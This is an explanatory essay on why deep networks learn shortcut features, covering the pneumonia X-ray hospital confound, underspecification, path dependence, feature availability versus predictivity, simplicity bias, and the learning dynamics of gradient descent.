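# Why deep networks learn shortcut features, and what gradient noise and data order have to do with it

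## The claim, and the parts of training it concerns

A deep neural network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights using examples that come with the correct answer. In shortcut learning, a network does very well on such examples while relying on some incidental property of them, then does badly wherever that property no longer predicts the answer.

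In a well-known case from radiology, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured each network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random X-ray without it, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from the two, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's patient network, which were not used in training. It also scored lower on each of its own hospitals separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The higher pooled score must come from comparisons between X-rays from different hospitals. The hospital alone is a good guide in those comparisons, because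 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Part of the signal was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most regions of an image were enough on their own. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the pneumonia model itself as having learned to identify hospitals. The original evidence shows that a network can identify the hospital from an X-ray, but it leaves open whether the pneumonia network did so.

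Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. They kept pneumonia at 5% overall in every set and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on the two hospitals pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
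| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on, and the worse they tended to do on images from Indiana. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so its column is imprecise (the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730). Even so, the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one.

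### The training loop

Suppose there are $N$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ (an X-ray) with a label $y_i$ (pneumonia or not). A network with weights $\theta$ turns the input into a prediction $f_\theta(x_i)$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how wrong the prediction is, close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The training loss is the average over all the examples:

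$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Moving every weight a little way against its slope therefore lowers the loss. Computing the slopes over the whole training set for every small move is expensive, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates them from a small sample of examples called a minibatch. If $B_t$ is the minibatch at step $t$, the update is

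$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t,\qquad g_t=\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_t}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The estimate $g_t$ is rarely equal to the gradient on all the data. The difference, $\xi_t=g_t-\nabla L(\theta_t)$, is the minibatch noise. A minibatch that happens to contain no Mount Sinai patients, for example, pushes the weights in a somewhat different direction from the full data.

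The program usually shuffles the training set, splits it into minibatches and takes one step for each. A complete pass through the training set is an epoch. Multi-epoch training repeats the pass, normally with a fresh shuffle, while one-pass training shows each example once. The program also usually draws the initial weights $\theta_0$ at random. Both the draw and the shuffles come from a random number generator, and the number that starts the generator is the seed. With the same seed, code, data and hardware behaviour, a run gives the same result each time. Changing the seed normally changes both the initial weights and the order of the examples, which makes it hard to tell which of them was responsible for a result.

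Practical training procedures add refinements to basic SGD. Zech and colleagues used a network of about seven million weights, whose initial values came from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used SGD with momentum, in which each step also carries over a share of the previous one (0.9 in their case). Their learning rate began at 0.01 and fell by a factor of ten after every epoch that brought no improvement on a held-out set, and training stopped after three such epochs. These choices are standard, and none is specific to lungs. The procedure lowers the loss on labelled pictures, and it can use any property of the pictures that helps to do so.

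### Features that are present, represented and used

A feature is a property of an input that a network can compute and use for prediction, such as an object's texture or shape, or the hospital that an X-ray came from. A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to work. The core feature is what the designers want the network to rely on, and it stays predictive when conditions change. For a network that detects pneumonia in X-rays, the core feature is how the disease changes the lung's appearance. Test data is in-distribution if it is drawn in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it is drawn differently, often so that the shortcut and core features predict different labels. Only out-of-distribution data can show which of the two a network relies on.

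Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a simple task, telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: use the shape, use the location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended rule, and a plain three-layer network learned to use location. It did well on new images with the same layout but performed at chance when location no longer predicted the answer.

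A network can also represent a feature without using it. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity that the input produces. The network represents a feature if an observer can read the feature off that activity, and it uses the feature if changing the feature changes the output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built datasets in which they tried to give different features the same role in the computation while varying other properties, such as the features' complexity. How strongly a feature appeared in the representation did not depend only on its role. Studying which features can be read off internal activity may therefore reveal little about what the network will do when conditions change.

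In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues inferred that the network used information about the hospital because its performance tracked the link between hospital and disease. This is good evidence that the network used hospital information of some kind, but only weak evidence that it used the metal tokens. A direct test, which they did not run, would have been to erase the tokens and check whether the predictions changed.

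### The argument for limited control

One explanation of shortcut learning puts the weight on SGD and the stream of examples it meets, and ends in a pessimistic conclusion about control. It has four premises, the last of them drawn from the other three:

1. Several features fit the training data.
2. The content and order of the data, acting through SGD, decide which of these features the network learns.
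3. That effect is largely random, or at least nobody can foresee it.
4. So practitioners have limited control over which features the finished model uses.

There is solid support for the idea that the training data leaves open which solution a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They argue that a pipeline that responds only to that score returns an arbitrary one of these predictors, even when one of them works for the right reasons. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account by three of the researchers behind the stars and moons example, similarly explains that data, architecture, optimiser and objective narrow down the solutions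 but still leave more than one.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of failure that the argument combines. In a structural failure, the shortcut improves the score on the training distribution, so the best-scoring predictor has to use it. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In an underspecified failure, a predictor that ignored the shortcut would have scored just as well, but the training pipeline happened to return one that used it. A structural failure should recur in every network trained the same way, while the defects caused by underspecification can differ from run to run.

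By this test, the pneumonia networks are a poor example of the argument they are often used to introduce. Pneumonia rates were 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at the other, so the hospital carried information about the label that the lungs alone may not have supplied, and training a network to predict the label would favor using both. A different shuffle seems unlikely to have helped. Changing the content of the data did help. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the gap between performance on data from the training hospitals and on data from elsewhere nearly disappeared, although the pooled AUC fell to 0.739. The stars and moons fit the argument much better, since either location or shape was enough to solve that task completely.

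The next premise, that data shapes what the network becomes, has a counterpart in the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that the structure of the training data shapes the geometry of the loss (pictured as a landscape over all possible weights), which shapes the course of training and, through it, the model's internal structure. It concludes that alignment requires understanding how data has this effect. The paper thus seeks control over what the network becomes, starting from much the same premise that the pessimistic argument uses to deny such control.

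The phrase "random, or at least nobody can foresee it" combines two different claims. An outcome is random here if it changes when someone repeats the run with another seed. It is unforeseen if nobody could say beforehand what it would be, which can be true even if it comes out the same every time. The Gradient's article contains both ideas. It says there is no reason to expect a preference for location or for shape in the stars and moons example, but later lists as a general lesson that networks always learn the easiest solution available. If that lesson is right, the network learned location for a reason and would do so again. Researchers can then study what makes a solution easy, including how reliably a feature indicates the label (its predictivity) and how readily a network can extract it from the input (its availability). Some of that research is still to be done. AISI, the UK government's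 AI Security Institute, lists among its problems for alignment researchers the question of which optimiser and architecture choices most strongly influence what a network learns, and whether a model of training could predict how sensitive the weights are to the data. Not knowing the answers limits control today, but it is no reason to think that the outcome is a matter of luck.

### Five causes under one name

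The claim that "SGD and the data" decide which feature a network learns refers to at least five factors. They differ in who or what sets them, and an experiment can vary most of them separately.

| Cause | What it is | What usually sets it | How to vary it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data content | Which examples the training set contains, and their labels | The people who collect and filter the data | Add, remove or reweight examples |
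| Data order | The sequence in which a fixed set of examples arrives | A random shuffle, unless someone plans the sequence | Keep the examples and initial weights, change the sequence |
| Minibatch noise | The gap between a minibatch's gradient and the full gradient | The batch size and the shuffle | Change the batch size; using all the data at every step removes the noise |
| Initial weights | The values from which training starts | A random draw, or earlier training on other data | Keep the sequence of examples, draw new weights |
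| Optimiser | The rule that turns gradients into steps, with its learning rate and momentum | The practitioner | Keep everything else, change the rule |

Architecture and loss function also influence what a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because its design makes it respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. But people choose the architecture and loss function openly, and the argument about control does not concern them.

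Data order and minibatch noise are the hardest pair to separate because a single shuffle produces both, but the update rule helps somewhat. If the weights stayed fixed for an epoch, the noise would cancel exactly, since minibatches of equal size together make up the whole training set. But the weights change with each step, and every gradient depends on their current values. The same minibatch can therefore push the weights in different directions early and late in training, which is how order can affect the result.

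An online discussion from 2022 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), a talk posted to a forum, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the network classifies by colour. Hubinger attributed this to inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning system to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. A commenter, TurnTrout, replied that cases like this have more to do with data. In TurnTrout's account, image networks classify by texture because standard training crops the pictures so tightly that texture survives and shape does not, and gentler crops produce networks that classify by shape. Hubinger answered that it makes little sense to ask which matters more, since a system could learn practically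 anything if only one of them were fixed. That seems right in principle, but TurnTrout's point is more useful to someone who wants to change the result, because anyone can alter the crops.

Evhub's account of how a network's history could determine what it becomes appeared to assume that every step moves in the direction that lowers the loss over all the training data. Another commenter, David Johnston, observed that on this assumption, different data can lead to very different behaviour, but reordering the same data cannot. If $\xi_t=0$ at every step, the update depends on the content of the data, the initial weights and the optimiser, but not on the order of the examples. An explanation of how features emerge one after another during training therefore doesn't need to involve the order of the examples, although discussions of shortcut learning often move from one to the other without noting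 the difference.

### Path dependence

The importance of a network's training history is usually called path dependence. A 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, defined it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on the details of its training, including the course that learning takes. When path dependence is high, small changes in training can greatly alter how the final model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and a feature learned early can remove the need for another that would have done the same job. When it is low, similar training runs produce similar models regardless of what happened during training. In a talk, Evhub considered both plausible but thought low path dependence slightly more likely.

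The definition of path dependence covers several properties, including how much final models differ across seeds, how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one, and how strongly an early intervention affects the result. The post grouped these on the guess that they go together, but acknowledged that it had no proof. It also concluded that high path dependence is mostly good news for anyone who wants to steer training, since early interventions would then have lasting effects. The argument for limited control reaches the opposite conclusion from the same sensitivity.

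Whether training counts as path independent also depends on what counts as the outcome. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference abstract from 2025, compared two routes through training on three small tasks, including handwritten digit recognition. On one route, the network improved steadily on training and test data together. On the other, it fitted the training data long before it began to generalise, a pattern known as grokking. Both routes led to the same features, encoded with different efficiency. This counts as path independence if the outcome is which features the network learns, but not if it includes how efficiently the network encodes them.

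The dispute under the 2022 post depended on a similar ambiguity. One commenter was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures because training results replicate so well. Another offered to take the other side of the bet and described a demonstration with a small network on toy data. The network learned one boundary between the classes with ordinary training and a different one with an L1 penalty, an extra term in the loss that favours small weights and pushes many of them to zero. When the penalty was on for about the first 100 steps and then off, the network learned a third boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 further steps even though the objective was by then the same as in the ordinary run.

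The same commenter then explained why replication does not settle the matter. If all but one in $10^{15}$ random starts led to the same kind of model, any practical number of repeated runs would look identical. Yet picking out the exception takes only about 50 bits of selection, because $\log_2 10^{15}\approx 50$, and a simple nudge such as 100 steps with a penalty can supply that much. The sceptic replied that they agreed on the facts but differed over the phrase "path dependence". A deliberate push might well change where training ends up, but the sceptic would not call training path dependent when the path hardly matters in the runs that ordinarily occur. Others in the thread doubted that one answer could hold for all training processes, and evhub agreed that designers can probably choose the degree of path dependence.

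There are two claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. Let $F(c,s)$ measure how far the final model relies on the shortcut when someone trains it with recipe $c$ (data, optimiser, schedule) and seed $s$. The first claim is that ordinary random variation changes the outcome, which is true if $F(c,s)$ varies with $s$ while $c$ is fixed. The second is that a deliberate intervention can change the outcome, which is true if some other recipe $c'$ that a practitioner could adopt gives a clearly different $F(c',s)$ for most seeds. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, since a network might take the same shortcut on every seed and drop it once someone rebalances the data. The X-ray experiment is evidence for the second claim because it compared recipes rather than repeated runs of one recipe.

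Even if reliance on a shortcut varies widely between seeds and no known training recipe shifts it, a practitioner with an out-of-distribution test could still train twenty networks and keep the one that relies on the shortcut least. Variation between seeds takes away control only from people who cannot tell the resulting models apart or can train only one.

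## What makes a feature attractive to a network

In the stars and moons task, location and shape predicted the training labels equally well, yet the network learned location, so predictive value alone cannot explain the result. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies a feature's predictivity and its availability (how easily a network can extract it) separately in artificial datasets, to measure how far one makes up for a lack of the other.

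### Predictivity against availability

Each example in these datasets begins as two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut feature and $z_c$ for the core feature. In examples of class $y=+1$ the numbers scatter around positive values $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$, and in examples of class $y=-1$ around $-\mu_s$ and $-\mu_c$, always with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of either number is therefore a guess at the class, and the feature's predictivity $\rho_i$ is the probability that the guess is right:

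$$\rho_i=\Pr\big(y=\operatorname{sign}(z_i)\big)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\operatorname{erf}\big(\mu_i/\sqrt2\big)\Big)$$

The error function, erf, converts the distance between the classes into a probability. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 throughout, which requires $\mu_c\approx1.28$.

The network never receives the two hidden numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers that mixes them:

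$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random unit vectors, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ are the amplifications. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without changing how accurately it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by what they call nesting: they passed a feature through several layers of a random network before it entered the input, so that the trained network had more computation to undo.

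Both features carry information, so even the statistically optimal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent. The researchers therefore defined a network's shortcut bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, an eight-layer network relied too much on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it did so even when the shortcut was the less predictive feature, and one of the trained networks plotted has a bias of 0.53. These results are averages over ten runs. The bias grew with the number of layers and also depended on the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. Networks with a linear activation had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, was enough to produce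 it.

A calculation for very wide two-layer networks is consistent with this. In a linear network, the predictions are equally sensitive to the two features regardless of their amplifications. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger product $\alpha_i\mu_i$ has more influence, so greater amplification can make up for lower predictivity. For example, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 ($\mu_s\approx1.04$) becomes more influential than a core feature with $\mu_c\approx1.28$ once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The derivation assumes little scatter within each class and replaces the ReLU network's exact formula with a quadratic approximation. It gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size, and the experiments on depth and activation functions used far larger amplification ratios, 64 and 32.

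In images, an object's area works like amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each shape encoded one feature. A ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, was biased towards the larger object, even when the smaller one was more predictive.

The researchers then turned to Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird's type agreed with the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds on mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or turning the background grey each restored some of that accuracy. Anyone preparing a dataset could make these changes, but they may also make land harder to tell from water,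 so they separate availability from predictivity less cleanly than the artificial data does.

### What an untrained network already contains

An experimenter sets amplification and nesting, but nobody knows the value of $\alpha$ for a feature in an ordinary photograph, so another measure of availability is needed. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen found one that takes little compute to get from the untrained network.

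Researchers generated 100,000 pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and fed them to two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, whose weights were still random. A linear readout of activity in the upper layers could recover colour best, then shape, then texture. The researchers then trained the networks on pictures in which two of the features each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less strongly represented feature sometimes became harder to recover than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label.

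This order is specific to those images. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture rather than by shape, so a feature's availability depends on how it appears in the dataset, and no ranking of shape, texture and colour holds for every dataset.

Hermann and Lampinen also tested which of two features a network uses. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature based on XOR, the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, which no single linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, the trained network relied more on the easy one. The researchers confirmed this by making each feature uninformative in turn.

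Each training step used the gradient on all 256 training examples, so there was no minibatch noise and the order of the examples could have no effect. The network still came to depend on the less reliable feature.

### Equally useful cues, unequal use

In most real datasets, the shortcut and the core feature differ in both predictivity and availability. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made the cues equally predictive. They took simple drawings that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation, and trained networks only on those in which all four cues indicated the same one of three classes, so a network could reach 100% accuracy using any one cue. They then tested each network on images in which the cues indicated different classes, to see which cue it used. A network that uses only colour scores 100% on these images when the labels follow colour,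 and 33.3%, or chance, when they follow any other cue.

They trained a plain feedforward network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, each from ten random sets of initial weights. Colour dominated in all three. The feedforward network and the transformer performed at chance on every other cue, while the ResNet-20 also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The preferences varied little between runs. When they removed colour from the useful cues, scale dominated instead.

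The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in photographs of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, all three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity and least on age. None of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on the training distribution, so the networks were probably also using something the researchers had not labelled.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preferences by the volume of weight space that each kind of solution occupies. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Many of these points fit the ambiguous training data perfectly, some by using colour and others by using shape or another feature. If the colour region is much larger than the rest, training will usually end there.

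They probed the sizes of these regions in two ways. First, they took networks that relied on a known cue, shifted the weights by a random amount, and retrained them on the ambiguous data. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that had used another cue drifted towards colour. Next, they traced a path through weight space from a network that used colour to one that used orientation, keeping the training loss close to zero. Networks along the path kept using colour until near the orientation end.

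The theory behind the explanation uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Earlier work had proposed that random weights produce a function $f$ with a probability of at most roughly

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the function's complexity, and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. Every extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling by a constant factor, so complicated functions must be rare. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Scimeca and colleagues used a substitute, the number of weights in the smallest ResNet-20 that could memorise the labels for one cue. Colour took about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were too few.

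This ranking matches the cues that the ResNet-20 used. The measured regions fit it less well, since the region for shape was larger than the one for scale. Random shifts around a few solutions and a path between two of them also sample very little of a space with so many dimensions. The volume account is therefore plausible and has some evidence behind it, but the volumes have not yet been measured directly.

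If this explanation is right, it also shows how training can be random at every step and still give the same result nearly every time. This can happen when almost all the solutions that training could reach share that result.

### Paying for a complicated rule

A ranking of cues by complexity does not tell anyone when a complicated but more accurate feature will displace a simple one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this with the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as a form of data compression. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels, and then send only the information needed to correct its predictions. A rule $p$ that takes $L(p)$ bits to describe, and leaves an average of $c(p)$ bits per label to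 send, has a total cost on $N$ examples of

$$\text{cost}(p,N)=L(p)+N\,c(p)$$

The first term is paid once and the second grows with the dataset. A complex rule becomes the cheaper choice when the bits it saves on the labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe it, which happens at

$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{c_{\text{simple}}-c_{\text{complex}}}$$

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the task is to sort pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. A colour rule takes 200 bits to describe and is right about 85% of the time, which leaves 0.6 bits per label to encode. A shape rule takes 2,000 bits and is right about 97% of the time, which leaves 0.2 bits per label. A third rule uses small watermarks that show where each picture came from. It takes 11,000 bits because it must list the watermarks, and it is right about 99% of the time, which leaves 0.1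 bits per label.

| Examples (invented figures) | Colour rule, total bits | Shape rule, total bits | Watermark rule, total bits | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 2,200 | 11,100 | Colour |
| 4,500 | 2,900 | 2,900 | 11,450 | Colour and shape tie |
| 20,000 | 12,200 | 6,000 | 13,000 | Shape |
| 90,000 | 54,200 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Shape and watermark tie |
| 500,000 | 300,200 | 102,000 | 61,000 | Watermark |

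If shape is the core feature, a learner that always picks the rule with the shortest total description, counting both the rule and the data encoded with it, will work on new kinds of pictures only if it has between 4,500 and 90,000 examples. It relies on colour when it has fewer and on the watermarks when it has more.

The formula also covers the experiments with equally predictive cues. If both rules predict the labels perfectly, the denominator is zero and no amount of data will make the network switch rules. More pictures of stars and moons in the same positions would never have led the network to use shape. For the pneumonia networks, the hospital probably added information beyond what the lungs supplied, so extra X-rays from the same unbalanced hospitals would favor the shortcut even more.

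Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures much like those in the example. Networks had to sort handwritten digits into those below five and those above it. The simple shortcut was the digit's colour, and the complex one was a watermark in the last column of pixels. The researchers could vary the number of possible watermark patterns.

To measure a rule's complexity in bits, researchers trained networks on larger and larger sets of data in which only one feature carried information. They then added up the extra loss the networks incurred before they had seen enough data to master the feature. A rule therefore counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. This measure depends on both the feature and the network, and computing it requires some training. It can still make real predictions about what networks will do when features compete, because it comes from other networks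 trained on the features in isolation.

The theory accurately predicted the dataset sizes at which trained networks switched features, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and actual sizes across configurations. When the researchers made colour a noisier guide to the label, networks switched away from it at smaller dataset sizes. A larger set of watermarks delayed the switch from digits to watermarks. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks switched gradually, using some of both features near the switching point.

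The test also confirmed that more data can hurt. Reliance on the digit's shape was highest at intermediate dataset sizes and declined as further examples made the watermarks worth learning. The usual advice to collect more data therefore helps against a shortcut that is simpler and less predictive than the core feature, but backfires when the shortcut is more complex and more predictive. It is harder to tell which kind a real dataset contains, because Marty and colleagues considered only rules that use entirely separate features, while real features overlap and each usually predicts the label only in part.

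### The part that architecture plays

A rival explanation is that the preference for simple features has little to do with training. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave untrained networks random weights, computed each network's output over a grid of inputs, and measured how complicated the resulting function was, for instance by how rapidly the output rose and fell across the grid. Nearly every ReLU network computed a simple, slowly varying function, regardless of its number of layers or the size of its weights.

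With tanh or sine activations, by contrast, complexity rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, lowered complexity, while units that multiply signals together raised it. The number of units per layer did not affect complexity. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, likewise produced repetitive and compressible text, to a degree that varied with the activation function.

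The same design choices affected which shortcut a trained network used. Teney and colleagues placed each handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and made both the digit's value and the colour's intensity predict the label. They adjusted a network's bias towards complexity by multiplying the input to its activation functions by a constant. Networks relied on colour when the constant was small, used the digit best when it was intermediate, and used the digit less well when it was larger.

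In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues had an algorithm design the activation function. They trained networks on pictures made of two tiles, a handwritten digit and a small photograph, each of which predicted the label. ReLU networks relied only on the digit, so they scored at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The designed activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph. But designing it required validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the researchers had to know which feature they wanted and have data that isolated it. The networks also went back to relying mainly on the digit when training ran for long enough.

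That return to the digit shows that architecture is only part of the cause. The 2024 study also states that its results do not invalidate earlier work on the biases of gradient descent. But it casts doubt on the conclusion of Scimeca and colleagues that the preferences depend solely on the cues, which they inferred because their three architectures agreed. Residual networks and vision transformers share several of the components that favour simple functions, so the architectures could have agreed because their designs share a bias.

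So far, "simple" has meant few weights, few examples needed, or an output that varies slowly. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the field still lacks a broadly applicable measure, and propose one based on how closely low-degree polynomials can approximate a network's output between pairs of data points. Without an independent measure, researchers risk calling a feature simple because networks learn it, then using its simplicity to explain why they learn it. Amplification, readability in an untrained network and the difficulty of learning a cue in isolation avoid this circularity, because researchers can establish each of them before the features compete.

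### How much room is left for chance

In these experiments, the choice of feature was consistent and predictable, contrary to the argument that control is limited because the choice is random or unforeseeable. Colour won from ten different starting points in each of three architectures. An easy feature beat a more reliable one even without minibatch noise. How readable two features were before training indicated which would dominate, and the compression account predicted the dataset size at which the dominant feature would change. A shortcut that appears in run after run must have a cause common to those runs, so a particular shuffle of the data can't explain it.

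However, the experiments mostly used features that differ greatly in availability. The rule based on $\alpha_i\mu_i$ and the formula for $N^*$ both imply that two features can be evenly matched. When they are nearly so, small differences between runs could plausibly decide the outcome. Hard features also seem to leave more room for variation. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks separately on the same task and correlated how they arranged the same pictures internally. The correlation averaged 0.62 for networks trained to recognise shape and 0.41 for those trained to recognise texture, the harder feature.

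Variation between runs also depends on how well the architecture suits the task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on tasks such as adding numbers and copying sequences. On some tasks, accuracy and learning speed differed hugely between random seeds. When they replaced the transformer's standard nonlinear functions with ones tuned to the task, most of this variation disappeared. They interpreted the original variation as a sign that the data allowed more than one solution and that the architecture was biased towards the wrong kind. The experiment measured accuracy, not whether the networks learned a shortcut or a core feature, and many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer on a different task. Even so, it shows that designers can change how much training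 results depend on the seed.

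## Why gradient descent learns the easy feature first

Hermann and Lampinen's network was biased toward the easier feature even without minibatch noise, so the average gradient must favour easy features. Theory suggests that this happens because the weights on an easy feature grow faster from small initial values, and because little gradient remains for learning other features once the easy one classifies the training examples correctly.

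### Growth from a small start

Growth is easiest to follow in a linear network, which multiplies its input by one set of weights after another with no activation function in between. Take the smallest case, with a single input $x$ (scaled so that its average square is 1), two weights $a$ and $b$, the prediction $abx$ and the target $sx$. Write $w=ab$ for the product. The squared-error loss, averaged over the data, is $\tfrac12(s-w)^2$, and gradient descent with very small steps moves the weights at the rates

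$$\frac{da}{dt}=(s-w)\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=(s-w)\,a$$

If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so $a^2=b^2=w$, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=a\frac{db}{dt}+b\frac{da}{dt}=2(s-w)\,w$$

The factor $s-w$ is the remaining error. The factor $w$ appears because each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor, so the gradient for a feature is small while the network barely uses that feature.

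Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, take this equation as their noise-free baseline for networks with many inputs and outputs. There the target is a matrix, which breaks down into modes. Each mode pairs a direction in the input with a direction in the output, and its singular value $s$ measures how strong the pairing is. For a two-layer network the equation then holds for every mode separately, provided that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the layers start out balanced, and the modes do not mix. Its solution, which goes back to work by Saxe and colleagues in 2013, is an S-shaped curve:

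$$w(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{w(0)}-1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

A mode is halfway to its target when the second term in the denominator equals 1, at $t=\ln\!\big(s/w(0)-1\big)/(2s)$. Starting from $w(0)=0.01$, a mode with $s=3$ reaches this point at $t=\ln(299)/6\approx0.95$, and a mode with $s=1$ reaches it at $t=\ln(99)/2\approx2.30$.

| Time | Strong mode ($s=3$), share of target reached | Weak mode ($s=1$), share of target reached |
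|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 17% |
| 2.30 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 97% |

The weak mode starts proportionally closer to its target but still falls far behind. At $t=1.5$, the network has nearly learned the strong feature and has barely begun to learn the weak one. This ordering comes from having two layers. With a single weight, the equation is $dw/dt=s-w$, and every mode that starts from zero is halfway to its target at $t=\ln 2\approx0.69$, whatever its strength.

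Corlouer and colleagues found that a six-layer linear network learned five modes in order of strength, starting with the strongest. Minibatch noise changed the timing but not the order.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar result for a nonlinear network, with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It assumes that each class consists of one input repeated many times and that the two classes activate separate neurons from the start. The time the network needs to reach a given confidence on a class is then roughly inversely proportional to the product of the class's share of the data and the length of its input vector. If one class is three times as common as the other and its input is twice as long, the network reaches that confidence on it in about a sixth of the time. Input length acts much like the amplification that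 Hermann and colleagues varied in their artificial datasets.

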